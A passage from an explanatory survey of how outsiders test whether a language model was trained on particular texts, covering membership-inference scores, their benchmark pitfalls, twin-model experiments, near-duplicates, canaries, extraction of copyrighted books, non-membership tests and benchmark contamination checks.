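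The loss score mostly measures how predictable a text is, so a standard copyright notice scores higher than a dense physics paper even if only the paper was in the corpus. The other scores are meant to correct for this. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program. Repetitive text is easy to predict but also compresses well, so the division removes some of its advantage.

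*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposed Min-K%, a score that uses only the words in a text to which the model assigns the lowest probability. It is based on the hypothesis that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very unlikely words, while a text from the training data contains fewer.

A probability of 0.02 can mean different things, however. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, compare each token with the alternatives at the same position:

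z = (log p − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a word drawn from the model's own predictions. Suppose the third token is one of five words with a probability of 0.02 each, and a sixth word has 0.9. Then μ is −0.49, σ is 1.14 and z is −3.0. If the token is instead one of 40 words with that probability, and another word has 0.2, z is only −0.5. The token is equally improbable in both cases, but the model strongly favours a different word only in the first.

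The reference ratio corrects for difficulty most directly, because a text that is difficult to predict is usually difficult for both models. If the reference model gives the third token a probability of 0.01 and the other tokens the same probabilities as the target does, its average is −1.31, and the ratio is −1.17 + 1.31 = +0.14. However, it is hard to find a reference model that resembles the target in everything except whether it saw the document.

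### Why the early results were misleading

To measure how well an attack works, researchers need to know which test documents were in the model's training data. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiMIA from 394 Wikipedia event pages written before 2017 and 394 created after the start of 2023. The training data for a model trained between those dates probably included the older pages and could not have included the newer ones. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for the loss score.

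But pages about 2023 are easy to recognise without a model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers that looked only at the documents and never queried a model. These did better than the best published attack on all eight benchmarks they tried, including these four:

| Benchmark | Members caught by best attack | Members caught blind | What the blind method used |
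|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (5% FPR) | 43.2% | 94.7% | Which words occur |
| arXiv papers (1% FPR) | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years of the papers cited |
| Image captions from LAION (1% FPR) | 2.5% | 8.9% | Character strings that translation software rarely produces |
| Project Gutenberg books (1% FPR) | 18.8% | 55.1% | Formatting, such as links ending in .htm instead of .html |

These benchmarks can't establish whether the attacks detect anything. The same doubt applies to an early finding about GPT-3. Shi and colleagues reported that Min-K% flagged more than half the excerpts from each of nearly 90 of 100 copyrighted books. They had set the cut-off by comparing books that ChatGPT had memorised with books first published in 2023. A blind classifier separated those two groups slightly better than Min-K% did, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.88. The 100 books all came from a collection compiled before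 2023, so their age alone might explain many of the flags.

Choosing closer dates helps less than one might expect. Das and colleagues found that arXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from one conference's template. Researchers still split benchmarks by date, partly because they have few other options for commercial models. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) tests an attack that needs only a model's text output, comparing Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 with events from 2025. *Gap-K%* (2026) tests another new score on WikiMIA.

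Open models allow a cleaner comparison. Developers shuffle training data, so the text a model processes just before a given point in training is statistically the same as the text it processes just after. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used versions of the Pythia models saved partway through training and compared text from before and after that point. Blind classifiers scored about 0.50, as expected. The attacks also scored about 0.50, and no AUC was significantly above chance across six methods and five model sizes. With 1,000 test documents in each group, however, the standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could easily have missed an AUC of 0.52.

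None of those six attacks used a reference model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested an attack that used 128. They trained each reference model on a random half of a dataset, so about half of the models were trained on any given document. They then compared the target model's loss on the document with the losses of the reference models that were trained on it and those that weren't. On target models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for one pass over their data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Training therefore leaves a trace, but it is faint even with 128 reference models.

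### An experiment with a twin

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured how faint the trace of a real document is after a real training run, using OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3. Pretraining on 4 trillion tokens was too expensive to repeat, so the team started from the Allen Institute's saved model and reran the official mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens.

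They first assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and had similar lengths and similar log-likelihoods before the stage began. They randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data and held out the other. The inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens.

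The team used the institute's original run as the reference. That run's seed fixes the order of its data, so the team could train their model on the same text in the same order, apart from the replaced passages. The original model was therefore nearly identical to theirs, except that it had not trained on the inserted documents.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and a search of 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data had found no overlap of 40 words or more. For each document, the team subtracted the twin's average log-likelihood per token from the new model's. They then subtracted the held-out document's difference from that of its inserted partner. The result averaged +0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, which means that training on a document once raised the probability of its typical token by about 2.2% relative to its partner.

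The effect is real. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, and the average difference was 40 standard deviations from what coin flips alone would produce. But the differences varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the average. The reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767 and identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

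A worse reference model makes detection harder:

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% FPR | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 0.566 | 1.6% | Not reported |
| The public model from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Every score computed without a reference had an AUC within 0.07 of chance. The AUC was 0.519 for loss, 0.517 for zlib, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.559 for Min-K%++. The team concludes that these scores mainly rank documents by difficulty, so they barely separate the two groups when both are equally difficult. An outsider could in principle train the third kind of reference in the table, but only with the developer's exact data mix, which is seldom public.

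The last column is about a different question, whether training included a whole collection. Individual differences are noisy, but noise shrinks when a tester averages over many documents. With an average effect 0.71 times the standard deviation, the number of pairs needed for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level is

n = ((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2

or 13 after rounding up. An author with 13 articles and 13 comparable unpublished ones could therefore have strong evidence about the set and almost none about any single article. Pooling evidence in this way is called dataset inference, and whether it could amount to legal proof is a separate matter.

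Some documents were much easier to detect than others. The 3.8% comes from using a single cut-off for all documents, and arXiv papers generally scored so high that they raised it for everything else. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each type of document, they caught 52% of the inserted Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Dividing each document's ratio by an estimate of its own noise raised the overall figure from 16.5% to 31.4%. To repeat this, a tester would need many known non-members of the same type and a reference nearly as good as the twin.

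The effect also weakens when the test text differs in form from the training text. The team inserted some papers as LaTeX, the code authors write them in, and tested the model on text extracted from the PDFs. Only about a third of the effect remained, though with 271 pairs the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 53%. Developers use different extraction programs, so an outsider will often test a different version from the one in the corpus.

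### How often a flag is right

As with any filter, the share of flags that are right, called precision, depends on prevalence:

precision = (TPR × prevalence) / (TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

If 0.2% of a million documents were members, roughly the share of training slots that Banaei and colleagues replaced, a test with a true positive rate of 3.8% would catch 76 of the 2,000 members. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 9,980 of the 998,000 non-members, so only 0.8% of the flagged documents would be members. That share would be 17% if 5% of the documents tested were members, and 79% if half were.

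So a flag has some value for a tester who already had good reason to suspect that a document was a member. Even then, roughly one flag in five is wrong, and the test misses 96% of members. A document that had a 50% chance of being a member before the test still has a 49% chance if it isn't flagged, so the absence of a flag is almost uninformative.

### Repetition, forgetting and spillover

Repetition makes detection much easier. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers several times and found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

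| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Papers caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | +0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | +0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | +0.1593 | 79% |

The percentages for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level and one or two held-out papers determined the cut-off. But Hayes and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, which raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Novels and news stories with many copies online should therefore be easier to detect than obscure pages, unless deduplication removes the copies. Developers can also repeat documents deliberately, as the Olmo 3 team did by using their highest-ranked web pages up to seven times.

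Models also forget documents they were trained on. In tests of 24 saved versions of the model, documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 training steps had a peak effect of 0.0843, of which at most 21% survived to the end. Documents inserted after step 20,000 peaked at only 0.0217 but kept up to 82% of that effect. Both groups ended at about 0.018, so early and late documents were about equally detectable at the end of the stage. The learning rate fell steadily to zero, so early documents changed the weights more but had longer to fade. With a different schedule, early documents could end up much harder to detect than late ones. Documents from pretraining, with trillions of tokens after them, may be harder still.

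The most troublesome result for anyone testing a real model is that the new model also improved on documents neither run had used. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, nearly twice the 0.0232 from inserting a paper. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and Stack Exchange posts 0.0066. About 90% of the inserted tokens were from arXiv, so the model had probably improved at arXiv papers in general, although differences in hardware and software between the two runs may have contributed.

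This spillover is harmless if the tester compares arXiv papers with other arXiv papers. Otherwise it can make the test badly wrong, and testing more documents doesn't help. When the team compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that it had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

After the team put both the new model and its twin through the official post-training, which turns a model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the test detected 4.7% of member documents at a 1% false positive rate. The strongest traces were often in different documents than before. Stack Exchange posts had been unusually easy to detect, but most of that difference disappeared.

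All these figures come from one small model and one training stage. Each inserted document may have been easier to detect because it began at the start of a training window, which ordinary documents often don't. The team chose the reference ratio in advance but added most of the other analyses later, including the tests on collections. They did not try attacks that use a model's internal activations or gradients, so a better method could exist. However, the attacks they did test would probably work less well on single documents for an outsider, who is unlikely to have a reference as good as the twin.

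### Other models and training stages

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, using documents from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A blind classifier averaged an AUC of 0.50. The best attacks, including zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, averaged 0.68. Zlib's average rose from 0.63 for the smallest model to 0.72 for the largest, with most of the gain below 13 billion parameters.

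Zlib scored 0.63 on the one-billion-parameter model, well above the 0.517 that Banaei and colleagues measured on a model of the same family and size. Banaei and colleagues matched their pairs on difficulty but *OLMo-Detect* did not, so some of its apparent success may come from members that were easier to predict. The kind of text also matters. A set of grade-school maths problems was far more detectable than anything else and accounts for the high scores in mid-training. Many of the other groups contained fewer than 300 documents, so small differences between them mean little. When *OLMo-Detect* deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, more than twice the best attack's margin over chance.

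Post-training data are harder to detect than small experiments suggest. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) post-trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 2.5 million examples, after holding out 250 random examples from each of four tasks as non-members. The best attack, Min-K%++, had an average AUC of 0.558. On general questions, its AUC was 0.758 when the model was trained on example answers, but 0.544 when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers and 0.491 when it was trained with reinforcement learning.

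The difference makes sense because only the first method directly trains the model to reproduce a given text. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so the reference answer may never appear in training. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, found that reinforcement learning on test problems can change a model's behaviour on them without a matching rise in likelihood-based scores. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a developer kept a problem out of reinforcement learning.

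When Zhang and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 examples to a million, one score's AUC fell from 0.927 to 0.517, where 0.5 is chance. In a smaller experiment, the loss-based score separated maths problems from general questions with an AUC of 0.949, although the model had trained on neither set. The separation reflected the difference in subject, but anyone who believed that one set came from the training data would have mistaken it for excellent detection of training examples.

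### Near-copies

Even a perfect comparison group doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates, which are common on the web. News agencies sell the same story to many papers, which cut it or change the headline, and a corpus may contain one version but not another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They took 200 groups of similar news articles and fine-tuned many copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, varying whether the training data included a particular article, other versions of it, both or neither.

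They set the cut-off for a 1% FPR in the usual way, using models trained on neither the article nor its near-copies. The test flagged 99.7% of articles that were absent from the training data but had a near-copy in it. It flagged absent articles without near-copies at close to the intended 1% rate. If one absent article in ten has a near-copy in the corpus, the overall FPR is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%.

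Deduplication did not solve the problem. The team removed near-copies with MinHash, set to catch articles that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences, and retrained the model. Among the families that remained, the false-flag rate was still above 90% at a nominal FPR of 5%. It was 10% for paraphrases in different words, so the test responds mainly to shared wording.

These rates come from fine-tuning, which left much stronger traces than a single appearance in OLMo 2's mid-training. In an ordinary pretraining run, near-copies would probably cause fewer false positives, but the test would also detect fewer documents that were in the training data.

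A high score is still good evidence that the training data contained some version of the text. The test had an AUC of 0.98 for distinguishing models trained on a near-copy from models trained on no version. A newspaper could use such a result to argue that a model had been trained on its reporting, but not that the developer had copied the article from the newspaper's own site. The developer might have taken it from another site licensed to republish it.

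In a second experiment with Wikipedia text, the team could identify the exact passage almost perfectly when their reference models had also trained on near-copies of it. To do the same with a commercial model, an outsider would have to know which near-copies were in that model's training data.

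## What can an outsider prove from the model alone?

An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on her work usually has to convince someone else, such as a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference can't do this, however good the attacks become. A convincing test needs a known false-positive rate, the chance that it would flag the work even if the model had never trained on it. They argue that nobody can work out this rate for a commercial model.

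They define the null hypothesis with a thought experiment. A developer has collected a corpus that includes the author's article and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete the article before training. Under the null hypothesis, the developer deleted it. The false-positive rate is how often the test would flag a model trained without the article, and measuring it requires training such models. Banaei and colleagues could do something close to this for one stage of OLMo 2, because the Allen Institute publishes its data and code. An outsider doesn't know what else is in a commercial corpus and couldn't afford to train on it.

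Researchers usually estimate the test's false-positive rate by running it on documents that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training, and counting how many it flags. That shows how one model treats many documents, but the false-positive rate for a disputed document depends on how often the test would flag it across models trained without it. Suppose that half of all models trained without the disputed article would give it a high probability, while every model gives other unseen articles a low one. A test that flags high-probability articles would flag none of the others, so its measured false-positive rate would be zero, even though its true rate for the disputed article is 50%.

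Newer articles also differ in subject and vocabulary, and the blind classifiers of Das and colleagues used these differences to beat the attacks. Comparing articles from just before and just after the end of data collection reduces the differences, but then the test works only for recent articles. Those may not be in the corpus, because a developer whose newest data date from February 2023 could have collected its arXiv papers much earlier.

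This is a strict standard. Civil courts often weigh evidence that has no exact error rate, and a careful comparison could still show that a developer more likely than not used a text. But a claimant who quotes a false-positive rate of 1% has to justify that number, and counting the newer articles that the test flags does not justify it.

### Comparing published text with unpublished drafts

Dataset inference pools weak evidence from a whole collection. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a writer supplies published passages and unpublished ones of the same kind, such as drafts. A neutral party with access to the model's probabilities calculates many membership scores for each passage. This party fits a linear model on half the passages to find a combination of scores that separates the published from the unpublished ones. It then applies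 that combination to the other half and compares the averages with a t-test. Because the test uses only the second half, chance patterns in the first can't count as evidence.

The team tried this on Pythia models and the Pile, where they knew which passages were in the training data. With 1,000 passages, they got a p-value below 0.1 for every part of the Pile they tested, and above 0.5 whenever the model had been trained on neither set. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, since a valid test would wrongly flag up to one innocent developer in ten. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a small model they had trained on five collections. The method detected four at a threshold of 0.1 but only two at 0.05, although the collections had just 500 to 650 documents each.

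The method assumes that the published and unpublished passages differ only in whether the developer could have trained on them. Drafts are usually less polished than the final text, so a model might give the final text a higher probability without having seen either. A writer could avoid this problem by tossing a coin to choose which of two equally finished versions to publish, as in the earlier example of the novelist.

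Even then, publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have published *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still give the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because so many web pages are about him. The objection is much weaker for an essay that hardly anyone quoted.

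### Controlling the share of false identifications

A copyright claim may need a list of works. In one lawsuit, the film company Strike 3 alleges that Meta infringed at least 2,396 of its films. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) describes a method that starts with a list of candidates and selects a subset in which, on average, no more than a chosen share is wrongly identified as training data.

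Each candidate first gets a p-value from its rank among documents known to be outside the training data. If there are 999 such documents and four of them look at least as much like training data as the candidate, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (999 + 1), or 0.005. The method then estimates what share of the candidates the model trained on and multiplies every p-value by one minus that share, which is 0.6 for an estimate of 40%.

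The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries. It sorts the p-values of the m candidates from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, where α is the allowed share of false discoveries. It then keeps the first k candidates. For example, with 100 candidates and α = 10%, keeping 20 requires the 20th smallest p-value to be 0.02 or less.

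In a test on WikiMIA with a target of at most 5% wrong identifications, 4.94% of the method's identifications were wrong, compared with 13.11% for a rival method. However, the method finds few training documents when the target is strict. In one test on GPT-NeoX-20B with a target of 10%, it found only 1.65% of them. In another test, it found 86%, but the target allowed half of the identifications to be wrong.

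The guarantee holds for long lists, and only if the non-members on the list come from the same distribution as the known non-members. WikiMIA meets this condition because all its non-members are recent Wikipedia pages. If a claimant had a list of old pages but only new pages for comparison, the condition would not be met, and the method might select many pages just because they are old.

### Planting a random string

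An author who makes a random choice before publishing can know the false-positive rate exactly. Suppose a news publisher draws one of 1,000 equally likely strings, hides this string, called a canary, in the code of an article's web page, and keeps the full list. Later, the publisher ranks all 1,000 strings by the log-likelihood a model gives them. If the model never trained on the canary, the draw had no effect on the ranking, so the canary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, and first place gives a p-value of 0.001.

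The chance that the published string ranks in the top k of N strings by luck is at most k/N. Zhang and colleagues show that this holds for any model, so nobody has to train another one for comparison. The publisher must draw the string uniformly at random from the list, and the string must be meaningless so that it doesn't influence other web pages. A judge would presumably also want proof that the publisher fixed the list and made the draw before testing the model. A publisher who plants 1,000 canaries should expect one of them to rank first by luck, so reporting only the best result would be misleading.

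Canaries can't help with work that is already online. A string that appears only once has little effect on the model, and an extraction program may strip hidden text from the page before training. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use the article. A high rank shows that the model was trained on the string, though possibly from a copy of the page on another site.

Watermarking spreads a similar random signal through the text itself. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and a program that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours green words. A model trained on enough of this text also uses green words more often, and the author tests for this by counting them in the model's output. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green words where ordinary writing would have about nine. The probability of this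 by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Watermark detection reportedly works even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. For a corpus the size of Dolma 3 Mix, 5% is about 300 billion tokens, far more than any one author or newspaper could supply. Watermarks are therefore more promising for small fine-tuning sets than for pretraining data.

### Getting the model to reproduce the text

An author who planted nothing can still try extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the text. The opening words of a newspaper article have so many plausible continuations that a model that never trained on the article is very unlikely to produce the real one word for word. Zhang and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This estimate treats all continuations as equally likely, which they admit is a simplification,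 and nobody can count the plausible continuations. But a long passage of distinctive prose has so many that the exact number hardly matters.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models. They calculated the probability that each model, given 50 tokens from a book, would continue with exactly the next 50, and repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which is very high for ordinary prose.

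Passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of generating covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from just "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model generated almost the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, though the researchers had to insert the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter.

They also ran the test on books published after Llama's training. In the example they report, no 50-token passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, a trillion times lower than their cut-off, except for copyright notices and popular quotations. Even when a passage can be extracted, that doesn't show which document the model learned it from. Microsoft's Phi-4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but those parts were famous quotations from the King James Bible and a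 speech by Barack Obama.

Failing to extract a book is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Llama's training data included Books3, a collection of pirated books that contains both *Harry Potter* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. With the same 1% cut-off, the researchers could extract only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim* from the 70B model. Most of the 200 books gave similarly low results, even though Meta had used them.

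### How long a match has to be

Short matches are much weaker evidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The test's false-positive rate, calculated from the newer passages, was 1.84%, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

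In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper says that prospective plaintiffs want to cite this result. The researchers prompted the models with detailed plot summaries, generated 100 continuations for each excerpt and counted every match of five or more words. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily match by chance. The summaries could also reveal the wording, although the researchers removed five-word phrases that appeared in the prompt. Cooper argues for the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also reports matches hundreds of words long, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

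A different objection is that models can complete text they never saw. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples including a list of consecutive dates and the terms of early American presidents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment, starting with passages that a small OLMo 2 model could complete, and many of these were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text is predictable or common in slightly different versions, so these results are a good reason not to rely on it. They don't explain how a model could reproduce a chapter of a novel without training on some copy of it.

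A book can also leave traces that are too weak to appear in ordinary output. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older works from the later book, then found the highest probability the model gave to any remaining passage. They counted a passage in the earlier book as memorised if its probability was higher than that. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. They found almost no sign of another book, *Killer Instinct*, although it was also in the training data.

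This test needs access to token probabilities because some of the cut-offs were as low as 10⁻²⁷, which is too low to test by sampling. Even at 10⁻²¹, generating a passage would take about seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. The cut-off is only the highest value in one comparison book, so it doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate.

Developers can weaken evidence from a model's wording by having the training data reworded before training. Van Dijk and colleagues raised this as a problem for disputes in January 2026.

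### Showing that a model did not use a text

A developer who wants to show that a model never trained on a collection needs more than a failed membership test. Shetty and colleagues designed a test called PRISM for this purpose. It relies on the tendency of models trained on similar web text to agree on which documents are hard to predict. Training a model on the documents changes how it ranks them by difficulty.

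PRISM needs a reference model that was not trained on the collection. The tester trains a copy of it on the collection while also training the copy to imitate the model under investigation. The copy approximates what the investigated model would be if it had been trained on the collection. The tester then ranks the documents by Min-K%++ under each of the three models. If the investigated model's ranking is closer to the reference's than to the copy's, the tester counts this as evidence that the investigated model was not trained on the collection. The p-value comes from repeating the comparison on 10,000 random resamples of the documents.

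In tests on eight collections, PRISM correctly cleared all four models that had not trained on them, with p-values of 0.0002 or less, and did not clear a fifth model that had. On unseen documents from the same eight sources, PRISM cleared the fifth model for seven sources and was inconclusive for the other.

However, the choice of reference model can reverse the result. The table shows p-values for the model that had trained on the data, so any value below 0.05 would lead an outsider to wrongly conclude that it had not.

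| Reference model | PubMed | Hacker News | arXiv | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.858 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.461 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.113 | 0.302 |

With either of the smaller reference models, the test wrongly cleared the model of having trained on three of the four collections. A developer who could choose the reference model could therefore determine the result. The p-value accounts only for chance variation between documents, not for the choice of reference model. PRISM also assumes that the developer used all of a collection or none of it. The trained model in these experiments had only 410 million parameters. For older web text, a capable reference model that wasn't trained on it may be hard to find.

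A developer could instead try to rebut an accusation with a training log. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) calls this a proof of repudiation. The log lists the batch of examples used at each step and the resulting weights, so that a third party can repeat the steps. The developer replaces every batch that contained the disputed example with another that changes the weights in almost the same way. The altered log appears to show that the same model could have come from data without the example.

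Kong and colleagues produced such logs for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method didn't work for unusual examples. Even a perfect log of this kind would show only that the developer could have trained the model without the example, and in these experiments the models had trained on it.

The altered logs may also be easy to detect. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so a verifier has to allow some error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this error and found that replacing batches often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who allows only the normal error would reject such a log, though a better method of replacing batches might still avoid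 detection.

### Estimating proportions from a tokenizer

An outsider can sometimes estimate the mix of languages and code in a developer's data from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, without running the model. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. Many developers publish the resulting list of merges, in order.

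Suppose the sample contains only English and code. The pair "th" makes up 3% of pairs in English and 0.5% in code, while a double space makes up 0.2% in English and 6% in code. If the double space comes first in the list, it must have been more frequent overall. With c as the share of code,

6c + 0.2(1 − c) ≥ 0.5c + 3(1 − c)

so c is at least 34%. Each merge gives more conditions of this kind, and thousands of them together can narrow the estimate to a small range.

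Hayase, Liu and colleagues introduced this method in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's was code. The models' own training data may have a different mix. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta built Llama 3's by extending GPT-3.5's, so the earlier part of its merge list reflects OpenAI's choice of text.

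## How can leaked test questions be found?

Developers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what a model can do. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Researchers call this contamination, whether the training data contains exact copies of test questions or items that pose the same task in other words. Leaked questions are easier to look for than most things in a corpus because many benchmarks are public and contain only a few hundred or a few thousand items.

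### Matching the words

Someone who holds the corpus can compare its wording with the test's. The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. Suppose a benchmark contains this question:

*A farmer has 17 sheep and buys 5 more at the market. How many sheep does he have now?*

A program lowercases the question and removes its punctuation, which leaves 19 words. With n set to 13, it lists the question's seven 13-grams (words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on up to words 7 to 19) and looks up each one in the corpus. The developer removes any training document that contains at least one of them. The table shows how many n-grams each of four training texts would share with the question.

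| Training text | 13-grams shared (of 7) | 8-grams shared (of 12) | 5-grams shared (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| A copy with "from the market" instead of "at the market" | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| "A shepherd has 40 sheep and sells half of them. How many sheep does he have now?" | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "Tom owns 17 ewes and acquires 5 others. What is the size of his flock?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

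The 13-gram check misses the copy when "at" is changed to "from", because "at" is the tenth word and all seven 13-grams contain it. A smaller n catches the altered copy, but n = 5 also flags the shepherd question, which is a different problem. None of these settings catches the last text, although it is the same problem as the original.

Developers have compromised on different n-gram lengths. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published reports and found lengths from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, with 13 the most common. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters. This check would also miss the altered sheep question, because its longest unchanged stretch is 45 characters.

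A match can also be harmless. The reading-comprehension test SQuAD uses passages from Wikipedia, so an overlap check can flag a Wikipedia article that contains none of the test's questions (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023, *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*).

### Searching for the same task in other words

Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3 to measure how many reworded test questions get past such filters. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. In one Olmo 3 post-training example, the task is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each 0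 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the MBPP problem into the Olmo 3 one.

To find candidates, the team used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its earlier training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. This took two days on eight H100 chips. For each test item, they then selected the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets.

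Similar texts often pose different tasks, so in the second step language models judged whether the candidates were duplicates. Gemini 3 Flash compared each test item with 100 of the candidates from each dataset, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged. The team labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure Flash's errors. Flash recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training item was a broader problem that included the test item, Flash missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs and 30.4% of those from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

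Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data. This is convincing for MBPP, since the single closest match was already a duplicate for about 90% of the exercises. But many of these exercises are so basic that any corpus with much code will contain them. For example, one exercise asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line C function that calculates it.

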